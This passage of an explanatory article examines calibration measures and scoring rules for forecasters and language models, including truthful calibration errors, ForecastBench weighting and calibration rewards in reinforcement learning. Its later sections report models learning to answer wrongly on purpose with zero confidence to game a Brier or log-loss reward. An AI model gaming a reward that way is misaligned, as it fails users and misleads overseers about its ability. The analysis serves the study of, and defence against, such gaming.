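The proof also requires independent outcomes, which news questions do not always have. Suppose a test set includes two questions about a two-person runoff, one on each candidate's chance of winning, and the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Exactly one candidate will win, so if someone forecasts 0.5 for both, the errors cancel whoever wins, and the repaired error is zero if both forecasts share a bin. Honest forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 get a positive error if they fall in separate bins.

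### The averaged two-bin error

Truthfulness holds for any bins that don't depend on the outcomes, but not all bins give a useful measure. A single bin only compares the mean forecast with the base rate, and would miss a forecaster who is too high on half the questions and too low on the rest. Hartline and colleagues propose the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), which one calculates as follows:

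1. Choose a split point at random between 0 and 1.
2. Put the forecasts below it in one bin and the others in a second bin.
3. Add up q − x in each bin, square the two sums, add the squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible split points.

The two-bin calculation in the previous section was the same except that it used absolute values, which make the measure untruthful. Because ATB averages over split points, errors that cancel at one split show up at another, so it is sound as well as complete. It also has no bin edges to choose, and a small change in the forecasts changes it only slightly. A program can calculate it exactly by sorting the forecasts and going through them once in each direction.

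Hartline and colleagues illustrate it with two questions whose true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives the ATB for each pair of outcomes.

| Outcomes | Probability | Saying 0.5 twice | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 3/16 | 0.25 | 0.203 |
| Yes, yes | 3/16 | 0.25 | 0.203 |
| No, yes | 9/16 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Yes, no | 1/16 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Expected value | | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Under the smooth calibration error, forecasting 0.5 twice has an expected error of 0.188, compared with 0.234 for honest forecasts. ATB removes the penalty for honesty, but on two known questions it doesn't reward honesty either.

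Honest forecasts do better when the questions are a random sample and the forecaster must choose a rule for answering them in advance. Suppose each of the two questions is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.25 or 0.75. Both may now have the same probability, in which case the errors of a constant 0.5 forecast tend to add up. Its expected ATB rises to 0.125, while that of honest forecasts stays at 0.094. Hartline and colleagues prove that in this setting only the true probabilities give the lowest expected ATB.

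### How little resolution counts

The figures 0.125 and 0.094 are the two forecasters' Brier scores, 0.25 and 0.1875, divided by two. In general, on a random sample of T questions, a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is its expected Brier score divided by T. Resolution therefore affects ATB, but its weight falls as the test set grows, while the weight of miscalibration does not.

On a test set of 965 questions, a calibrated model with real information has a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.204 for the base rate, but its expected ATB is only 0.00004 lower. A constant forecaster would raise its expected ATB by the same amount if it were 0.6 percentage points away from the true base rate. It would have to be about 20 points away to raise its Brier score by as much as its lack of resolution does. The ATB of a constant forecaster also varies by about 0.0003 from one random test set to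 another, so a single audit can easily rank it ahead of the informed model.

ATB would also be hard to use as a training target. Suppose half of a large set of events are certain to happen and the other half are certain not to. A model that predicts 0.5 for all of them has an ATB of zero, and so does a perfect model. A model halfway between them, which predicts 0.75 for the events that happen and 0.25 for the others, is underconfident and has an ATB of 0.016. Training that started from the constant 0.5 forecast and took small steps to lower ATB would stay there, even though the Brier score improves from 0.25 for the constant forecast to 0.0625 for the halfway model and 0 for the perfect one. Every proper score must improve as a forecast moves towards what happened, but calibration can get worse on the way. Hartline and colleagues discuss this conflict as a reason why a truthful calibration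 measure might have seemed impossible.

These limits arise because a calibration measure must vanish for every calibrated forecaster, so it cannot heavily penalize the uninformative ones. A truthful calibration measure keeps an audit from penalizing honest forecasts, but an auditor who cares about resolution also needs a proper score or a measure of ranking such as AUC.

### Several possible answers

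Lu and colleagues extend the repair to questions with more than two possible answers. For classwise calibration, they apply the squared error without division to each answer separately and average the results. The average is truthful because the forecast for each answer is an ordinary yes-or-no forecast.

The more common practice of checking only the highest probability needs a further correction, because the forecaster can influence which answer is checked. Suppose options A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. An honest forecaster puts A first and has an expected squared error of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 on a single question. A forecaster who reports 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32 puts B first with exactly the right confidence, and has a lower expected squared error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, even though B is less likely than A.

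Lu and colleagues add a term to the calibration error: the share of wrong answers divided by n, the number of questions. In the example, the totals become 0.75 for the honest forecaster and 0.8775 for the other. The added term is at most 1/n, so it hardly changes the measured calibration of a large set. A language model trained with a calibration reward may have a similar incentive to answer wrongly, which *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls confidence reward hacking.

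Lu and colleagues tested their measures on the image classifiers mentioned in the previous section, after adjusting each one's probabilities with a single number fitted on separate images. The two truthful errors did not show the reversal seen with the usual error, and more accurate classifiers had lower calibration error at every bin size tested. This stability comes partly from how the truthful errors are defined, because for a calibrated classifier the expected value of each is a proper loss divided by n, whatever the bins. Their agreement with accuracy is therefore mainly agreement between two measures of predictive quality. Lu and colleagues also caution that their guarantees assume nearly calibrated models, and that language models are often far from calibrated after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

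### Forecasts made one after another

So far the forecaster has stated all its probabilities before learning any outcome. In a forecasting tournament or a daily weather service, the forecaster learns some outcomes before making later forecasts, which gives it another way to improve its calibration record.

Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence of blocks of three events. The first event in each block is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the coin will probably not land heads exactly 50 times, so the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.013.

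A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin. If it lands heads, the forecaster says 0.5 again for the event that cannot happen. If it lands tails, the forecaster does so for the event that is certain to happen. The other of these two events gets its correct probability of 0 or 1. Each block therefore adds one yes and one no to the record at 0.5, so the ECE is exactly zero. The strategic forecaster cancels the bad luck in its coin forecasts by deliberately giving the wrong probability for one event in every three. Its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's expected 0.083.

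ATB does not prevent this, because the strategic forecaster's ATB is also zero. The proof for ATB requires that the bins do not depend on the outcomes, but here the forecaster chooses each bin after seeing how the coin landed.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can be perfectly truthful, complete and sound for such sequences, even when the outcomes are independent. The argument is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose ten fair coin flips are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. Once in 1,024 sequences, on average, all ten coins land tails. The honest record then contains ten forecasts of 0.5 with no heads, followed by ten correct forecasts of 1. A forecaster who instead keeps saying 0.5 ends up with ten yes and ten no outcomes at 0.5, which looks perfectly calibrated.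 With long enough sequences, a complete and sound measure must give that record a better score. A forecaster who does this only after ten tails, and is otherwise honest, therefore scores slightly better on average than one who is always honest. The full proof also covers measures that take the order into account.

The advantage in this argument is small because the situation that allows it becomes half as likely with each additional coin flip, so nearly truthful measures are possible. Haghtalab and colleagues include each event in the audit with probability one half, calculate the smooth calibration error on the selected events, and average over all selections. A forecaster who doesn't know which past errors will count can't reliably cancel them, so the error of honest forecasts is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error.

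Gokul and colleagues bring that factor very close to 1 for long sequences. They subtract an allowance for sampling noise from a calibration error, set negative results to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance removes nearly all of the penalty that honest forecasts receive by chance. The Brier term always penalizes deliberately wrong forecasts, so here too a proper score provides part of the incentive to be honest.

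### Has training produced constant confidence?

A model trained only to lower its ECE could be expected to end up giving every question the same confidence. There is little evidence on whether language models do this, partly because ECE is not defined for a single response and developers seldom use it as the only reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that ECE would reward a constant confidence, and also reports AUC for that reason, but its example is hypothetical. Turtel and colleagues' models did not collapse to a constant, as all of them ranked questions at least as well after training as before. But they were trained on proper scores, which penalize a loss of resolution.

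A milder version of the problem does occur, where ECE fails to distinguish an informative confidence signal from a much less informative one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of getting a confidence from a language model, after predicting that their calibration would differ. The ECEs were 0.036 for the confidence the model stated, 0.037 for a signal from inside the network and 0.043 for a signal based on the model's behaviour, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the stated confidence under Murphy's decomposition. The figures come from partly different sets of questions, so the size of the difference in resolution is uncertain.

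*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with GRPO and a reward for correctness plus a Brier term. Over 437 steps, the mean stated confidence was nearly constant, staying between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. Changes in accuracy alone made the ECE fall from 0.194 to 0.121 and later rise to 0.222.

The model's mean confidence stayed above its accuracy and its individual confidences still varied, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.75, so it had not collapsed to the base rate. A collapse would have brought mean confidence down to accuracy and the ECE close to zero. In the first 43 steps the Brier score was 0.200, the same as for a constant confidence of 72.3%, the model's accuracy at the time. Overconfidence had cancelled the gain from telling good answers from bad ones. The paper describes the runs as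 lightly tuned and concludes only that calibration did not emerge easily in this set-up.

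## How weighting questions sets priorities and hides errors

An average score depends on how much each question counts. Usually each question counts equally, so topics with more questions have more influence on the score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing language models with human forecasters. Of 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and unrest. All of these ask whether the number of events such as riots in a country will exceed its recent average, or ten times that average. With equal weights, about half the score would measure skill at this one task.

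Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* how ForecastBench limits this. Each round has 250 "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and 250 "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as ACLED. The benchmark averages the scores for each type separately, then averages the two results.

Weighting question types equally can give individual questions very unequal weights. The benchmark's human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum, counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions for them. One market question therefore affects their overall score about nine times as much as one dataset question.

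### Fixed weights

If question i has weight wᵢ, the expected total Brier score is

Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If the weights are positive and fixed in advance, each squared term is smallest at qᵢ = pᵢ, so honest reporting is still the best policy, as it is under any other proper scoring rule. The weights matter when a model cannot fit every type of question.

If a model must give the same confidence to two types of question, with true rates of 0.9 and 0.5, its best choice is the weighted average of the two rates.

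| Weights | Best shared report | Brier regret, 0.9 type | Brier regret, 0.5 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.82 | 0.0064 | 0.1024 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.58 | 0.1024 | 0.0064 |

Replacing the Brier score with log loss would not change the best reports in this example. The expected score of a fixed report is linear in the true probability, so two question types with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 score the same as a single type with their weighted average rate. The developer's priorities therefore affect the best reports only through the weights. If a model can give more than one shared number but can't fit every question type, its best reports depend on both the weights and the scoring rule.

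### Weights that depend on the outcome

A developer who weights questions by their outcome changes the best report itself, even for a model that can fit everything. If yes outcomes count five times as much as no outcomes, the expected Brier score for an event with probability p is

5p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest at

q = 5p ÷ (5p + 1 − p)

For p = 0.1 this gives 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 36%. The weighting multiplies the odds by five, from 1:9 to 5:9, under every strictly proper rule.

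Developers often use such class-weighted losses when one outcome is rare, because an unweighted classifier may hardly ever predict it. This is reasonable if users only see a yes-or-no verdict. With a weight of five, the forecast passes 0.5 when the true probability passes one sixth, which is the right threshold if a missed event is five times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who reads the 36% as a probability will be badly misled, though dividing the odds by five recovers the correct 10%. The artificial prior in Brümmer and Doddington's speaker recognition experiment was a weighting of this kind. It did not distort their result because the system outputs a measure of the strength of the evidence, which does not include the prior.

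Focal loss makes the weight depend on the forecast as well:

Focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × log q if the event happens, −q^γ × log(1 − q) if it does not

Researchers at Facebook introduced focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in images, where most candidate regions are empty and easy to classify. It multiplies the log loss on each case by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With γ = 2, a common setting, a forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens gets a weight of only 0.01, so training concentrates on cases the model gets wrong or is unsure about.

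Focal loss is not proper. With γ = 2, the report that minimizes expected loss is about 0.69 when the true probability is 0.9, and about 0.85 when it is 0.99. This pull towards 0.5 can offset the overconfidence of a network that has memorized its training data, but the two errors need not be the same size. The best report still rises with the true probability, so a model at the optimum ranks questions correctly, and a suitable increasing function can convert its outputs back into probabilities.

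Choosing questions by outcome has the same effect as weighting them. Paleka and colleagues point out that the news mostly covers things that happen, so questions generated from news articles tend to have the answer yes. If an event is five times as likely to become a question when it happens, about 36% of questions about events with a true probability of 10% will have the answer yes. A model trained on these questions with an ordinary proper score will learn to forecast 36% for such events.

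In the extreme case, one outcome has no weight. Some datasets include only questions that had resolved by a certain date. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can enter such a dataset in 2024 only if the answer is yes, so a forecaster who knows how the dataset was built should say 100%. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for someone who knew the cutoff date.

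Similar weights can arise when forecasters revise their forecasts over time. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains how the forecasting platform averages a forecaster's score over the whole period a question is open. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening and can happen only halfway through the period. If the platform averaged scores only until the question resolved, the first half would make up the whole score if the event happened but only half of it otherwise. The best early forecast would then be 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%. Metaculus avoids this by averaging up to the scheduled closing date and counting the score after the event as zero. The first half then has the same weight whatever happens, so the best early forecast is 40%.

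### Errors that cancel between types of question

Fixed weights do not distort honest forecasts, but they can hide errors in an audit. Suppose a model forecasts 0.7 for both of the earlier question types, whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.5. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, 70% of the events happen, so the pooled ECE is zero even though the error within each type is 0.2. Finer bins would not reveal this error, because all the forecasts are identical. The Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a model that forecasts 0.9 and 0.5, but it doesn't show where the errors occur.

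The ECE is also zero only for this mix of questions. If 80% of the questions in a test set are of the first type, 82% of the events happen and the same model has an ECE of 0.12. A user who only asks questions of the second type gets forecasts of 70% for events that happen half the time.

One remedy is to measure calibration separately for each group of questions, but the result depends on how the questions are grouped. Suppose the true rates are as follows, with the same number of questions in each cell.

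| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Economics | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A model that always predicts 0.7 can be wrong by 0.2 on every question and still pass separate audits by subject and by horizon, because the average within each subject and each horizon is 0.7.

Computer scientists introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, in 2018 in work on fairness. It requires calibration at every forecast level within every group on a given list, and the groups may overlap. For each group and each forecast value v, the average of x − q over the group's questions with forecast v must be close to zero, with more tolerance for small groups.

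The standard method searches for a group and a forecast value where the gap is too large, shifts those forecasts by the gap, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score on the data by the share of questions shifted times the squared gap. If the list contains the four cells of the table, the first correction changes 0.7 to 0.9 on a quarter of the questions and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. After four corrections it is 0.17. The procedure has to stop because the Brier score cannot fall below zero. If it corrects only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1% of the questions, each step lowers the score by at least 0.0001, so there are at most 10,000 steps.

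Multicalibration also rules out a constant forecast whenever groups on the list have different base rates. Unlike ordinary calibration, it therefore requires some resolution, but only for differences between listed groups. Whoever draws up the list decides which users can rely on the probabilities. If a hospital lists age groups and sexes but not patients with a rare combination of diseases, the guarantee does not cover errors for those patients.

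Checking calibration separately in more subjects requires more data. Turtel and colleagues tested on 965 questions about politics, geopolitics, economics, business, science and sports, but their calibration results pool all six subjects. If the questions were divided equally, each subject would have about 161. Noise alone would then give a perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.165 an average gap of about 0.026 between its mean forecast and the observed frequency in a subject. Its ECE within a subject would be about 0.08 with ten equally filled bins.

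Lu and colleagues average the truthful squared error from the previous section over the possible answers. It can be averaged over subjects or overlapping groups in the same way, as long as the groups aren't based on outcomes. Among questions a model answered wrongly, for instance, any confidence above zero looks like overconfidence.

### Why lopsided questions produce good Brier scores

An average score also reflects how predictable the questions were. Someone who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a base rate of 50%, 0.0475 for 5% and 0.0099 for 1%. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question on whether each will be elected. A forecaster who says 1% every time gets 0.0099. Adding these 100 questions to 100 others with even odds would lower an uninformed forecaster's average from 0.25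 to 0.13, even though the conclave questions all concern a single election.

In another of their examples, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others. A second knows only the base rate for the 5% questions, but lowers the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The log loss in the table assumes that the second forecaster does this with calibrated forecasts of about 0.18 and 0.82. A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a reference forecaster's score. Here, the reference forecaster knows only the base rates.

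| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average log loss | Skill from pooled Brier scores | Average of the two types' skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.149 | 0.446 | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.347 | 16% | 50% |
| Better on even odds | 0.099 | 0.338 | 34% | 20% |

Paleka and colleagues conclude that a benchmark based on the average Brier score will favour the second forecaster. Log loss also favours the second, but only slightly, because it puts more weight on low probabilities. Averaging the skill scores of the two question types puts the first forecaster ahead. This method divides the rare-event scores by 0.0475 and the others by 0.25, so a given improvement counts about five times as much on a rare event. A skill score can therefore be another way of weighting questions.

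### Skill against a reference

The choice of reference forecast matters as much as the choice of average. Turtel and colleagues' untrained model has a skill of 26% against a constant forecast of 50%, and their model trained with the Brier reward has 34%. Against the constant forecast of 27% from the previous section, the figures are 9% and 19%. Most of the untrained model's apparent skill against the 50% forecast could come from giving generally low probabilities, since the events in these questions usually don't happen.

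Dividing by a number fixed in advance does not affect propriety, but auditors usually divide by the reference's actual score on the test questions, which depends on the outcomes. Suppose ten independent events each have a 10% probability, and the reference forecast is 10% for each. If none of them happens, the reference's score is very low, and dividing by it greatly magnifies the forecaster's errors. A forecaster therefore maximizes their expected skill score by reporting about 1.8% for each event. With 1,000 such events, the best report is 9.9%, so this is mainly a problem for small samples.

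Subtracting the reference's score avoids the problem, because the forecaster cannot influence the amount subtracted and so has the same incentive as under the original rule. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint by developers of forecasting systems, also recommends differences over ratios. It points out that subtraction cannot change a ranking if everyone answers the same questions, because everyone's average moves by the same amount. In all 25 ForecastBench rounds it examined, ranking models by their advantage over the market price gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

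### Difficulty adjustment in ForecastBench

Subtracting a baseline for each question can change a ranking when forecasters answer different questions, because their raw averages depend partly on which questions they answered. *An IRT forecasting model* addresses this problem by estimating each event's difficulty and each forecaster's expertise together. In ForecastBench, for example, the superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, while recent models have answered only later ones.

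The benchmark therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. According to Dominus, the main leaderboard measures a market question's difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the price is 0.8 and a forecaster says 0.9. The adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 if the event happens and 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 if it doesn't. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores.

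The adjustment for market questions is proper because the market's error does not depend on the forecast. Multiplying by difficulty would reward misreporting. Suppose the market price is 0.2 and the forecaster also believes 0.2. The market's squared error is 0.64 after a yes and 0.04 after a no, so using these as weights would count the yes outcome 16 times as much, and the forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 0.8. For dataset questions, a forecaster's own scores affect the estimated difficulty, but only slightly if many others answered the same questions.

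Dominus cites simulations by the benchmark's makers in which rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The adjustment assumes that a harder question raises everyone's score by the same amount. In the actual data, when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. Forecasters who get many hard questions therefore look somewhat better than they should. The effect is negligible for the superforecasters, since allowing for their mix of questions changes their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

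The published number has gone through another transformation. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index is strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. They withdrew the claim in March 2026 after a reader objected. As with the RMS calibration error, taking the square root removes the guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score, but the distortion almost disappears in a large set. With 500 independent events that each have a probability of 0.1, reporting about 9.9% instead of 10% gives the best expected index. The Forecasting Research Institute says the error does not affect the benchmark's ranking. This is correct for a given set of forecasts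 because the transformation preserves their order.

The index makes scores easier to read but doesn't make them easier to compare between sets of questions. If all the questions have a base rate of 10%, someone who always says 10% gets an unadjusted index of 70%. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty first, then adds back the average difficulty of all questions so far, and that average changes as more questions resolve. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score stayed the same. The index fell because the average difficulty had risen by 37%.

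In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, an AI system led them by 76.6 to 75.6. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, also objects that the comparison extrapolates between different sets of questions. The adjusted scores are a better guide than the index because the moving average does not affect them, but they also depend on this extrapolation.

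Once the market's error is subtracted, an adjusted score of zero means that a forecaster did as well as the market price on the due date. Dominus tested 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test is slightly harsh because the prompts show a price from ten days earlier. That price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the due date, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw.

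Earlier averages across market questions hid how much some models relied on this price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was the best language model on these questions, ahead of several newer models, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of 122 were exact copies. Its Brier score was good because the market's was good. A forecaster with a worse average but some independent information might be more useful to anyone who can already see the price.

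### Scores relative to other forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus publishes two main scores, both based on the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an even chance. For yes-or-no questions it equals

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. The score is proper, but forecasters can expect more points on events whose probabilities are far from 50%. Someone who always says 10% averages 53 points on events that each have a 10% probability, while nobody can expect more than zero on events whose true probability is 50%.

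The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the same question. An easy question is easy for the others too, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The score remains proper because a forecaster's own report does not affect the others' log scores. But the same forecast scores higher against weaker competitors. Metaculus says it doesn't think a single perfect metric exists, so it separated the two scores.

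Relative scores can also affect which questions people answer. *Scoring Rules*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, notes that scoring people against the community's average Brier score encourages them to forecast only on questions where they think they know more than the community. Relative scores can also be improper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, is not proper.

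Metaculus tournaments add up each forecaster's Peer scores and count unanswered questions as zero, so forecasters benefit from answering any question on which they expect even a small advantage. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of this sum, if it is positive. Squaring rewards risk somewhat, because the expected square of a sum is the square of its mean plus its variance. With n independent questions and a steady advantage, the squared mean grows with n² and the variance only with n, so the variance matters relatively less as n grows. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. Contests with a single prize reward risk much more strongly.

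### Questions that depend on the same event

The assumption that questions are independent is often the weakest. If ten questions all depend on one election, a good guess about the election counts ten times. Metaculus gives lower weights to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament. If each of the ten had a weight of 0.1, together they would count as much as one ordinary question. If the platform fixes these weights before the outcomes are known, an honest forecast still has the best expected score.

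Giving connected questions lower weights helps when they are a small part of the set, but not when one event influences every question. Paleka and colleagues show this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the later flips have a 2/3 or a 1/3 probability of heads. Before seeing any flips, an honest forecaster gives each one a 1/2 probability of heads and has an expected log loss of 0.693 in either case. A forecaster who bets on 2/3 and gives that probability for every flip has an expected log loss of 0.637 if the bet is right and 0.868 if it is wrong.

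The gambler's average over the two cases is 0.752, which is worse than the honest forecaster's, as it must be under a proper scoring rule. But in each case somebody who made the right bet will probably finish ahead of the honest forecaster. Adding more flips does not solve this, because any two flips have a correlation of 1/9. The share of heads will always vary from test to test at least as much as it would with nine independent flips. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that the outcome of an event such as the 2024 US presidential election is unknown in only one of them.

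## Scoring confidence when the model also chooses the answer

A model that forecasts an election cannot change who wins, so it can only improve its expected score by stating a better probability. But when a model answers a question and then says how confident it is, the event it forecasts is that its own answer is correct, and it can prevent this by answering wrongly on purpose.

Suppose the best answer a model can find has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives this answer and states a confidence of 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0%, its Brier score is zero, the best possible.

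If the reward is minus the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. If the reward is minus the log loss, it earns p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both expressions are zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so the model gets the highest reward by always being right or always being wrong. On difficult questions, always being wrong is far easier. Propriety doesn't stop the model from choosing wrong answers, because it only guarantees that the honest confidence is best for a given answer.

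Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a model can learn this shortcut during training. They trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, on four sets of questions. With the Brier score or log loss as the only reward, the model got at most 0.03% of the test questions right at any level of difficulty. When rewarded for correctness alone, the same model got between 21% and 95% right. Damani and colleagues had warned of this risk in two earlier training methods that reward only good confidence estimates.

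### Adding a reward for correct answers

The obvious remedy is to pay for correct answers as well, as Damani and colleagues did with the combined reward from the first section, which is correctness (1 or 0) minus the Brier score. Its expected value is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. With honest confidences, the expected reward is p², so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. This is the theorem behind RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

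The theorem depends on the size of the calibration penalty. If the developer doubles the Brier term, an honest report earns p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5. If the developer replaces the Brier term with log loss, an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero under every scheme in the table, so it beats an honest attempt wherever the entry is negative.

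| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and twice Brier | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues work out in general which schemes are safe. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model expects p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and the slope of this expression is

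f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

The bracketed term is the slope of the expected reward with respect to stated confidence, evaluated at the honest report. Under a proper scheme the expected reward peaks there, so the term is zero. Becoming more accurate therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f, the reward for a right answer, rises with confidence and g, the reward for a wrong one, falls, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence. A proper scheme is therefore safe if, at 0% confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

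The combined reward just passes this test, because both answers earn 0. With twice the Brier penalty, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. With log loss, the right answer earns minus infinity, so no finite bonus for correctness can make up for the penalty. Damani and colleagues say their theorem extends to any bounded proper rule, which excludes log loss. The bonus still has to match the bound, as the doubled Brier penalty shows.

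Log loss can be used so that every right answer earns more than any wrong one, if the developer limits the range of confidences and shrinks the penalty. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the model stated a whole percentage, and their program treated 0% as 1/202 and 100% as 201/202. One of their schemes divides the log loss by ln 202, or about 5.3, and subtracts the result from 1 for a right answer or from 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with the lowest confidence then earns 1 − (ln 202 ÷ ln 202) = 0, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns slightly less than 0. Right answers would no longer always earn more if the model could express confidences below 1/203.

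### What the combined reward achieved

As the first section showed, the combined reward greatly lowered ECE on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The next table adds Damani and colleagues' results for the untrained model and for six benchmarks unlike the training data. The last column is the average combined reward, which equals accuracy minus the Brier score.

| Training | Test | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Average combined reward |
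|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Correctness only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| None | Six others | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Correctness only | Six others | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Correctness and Brier | Six others | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The ECE there was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained on correctness alone but seven times the figure on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also collected several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of those that contradicted each other, which should total no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

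The reward improved calibration more than the accompanying instruction to reason about uncertainty did. When the correctness-only model received the same instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when it had to skip the reasoning about uncertainty. However, the average probability that the correctness-only model assigned to the tokens of its answers ranked those answers better than the trained confidences did, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.69, although it was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36.

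In a second experiment, on mathematics, one version of the model was first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. On other subjects, this version had a better ECE than the version trained with the combined reward alone, 0.18 against 0.25, but its accuracy was lower, 43.8% against 50.9%, so an auditor who compared only ECE would have chosen the less accurate version. Its average combined reward was also slightly lower, 0.20 against 0.23.

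### How exploitable rewards fail in practice

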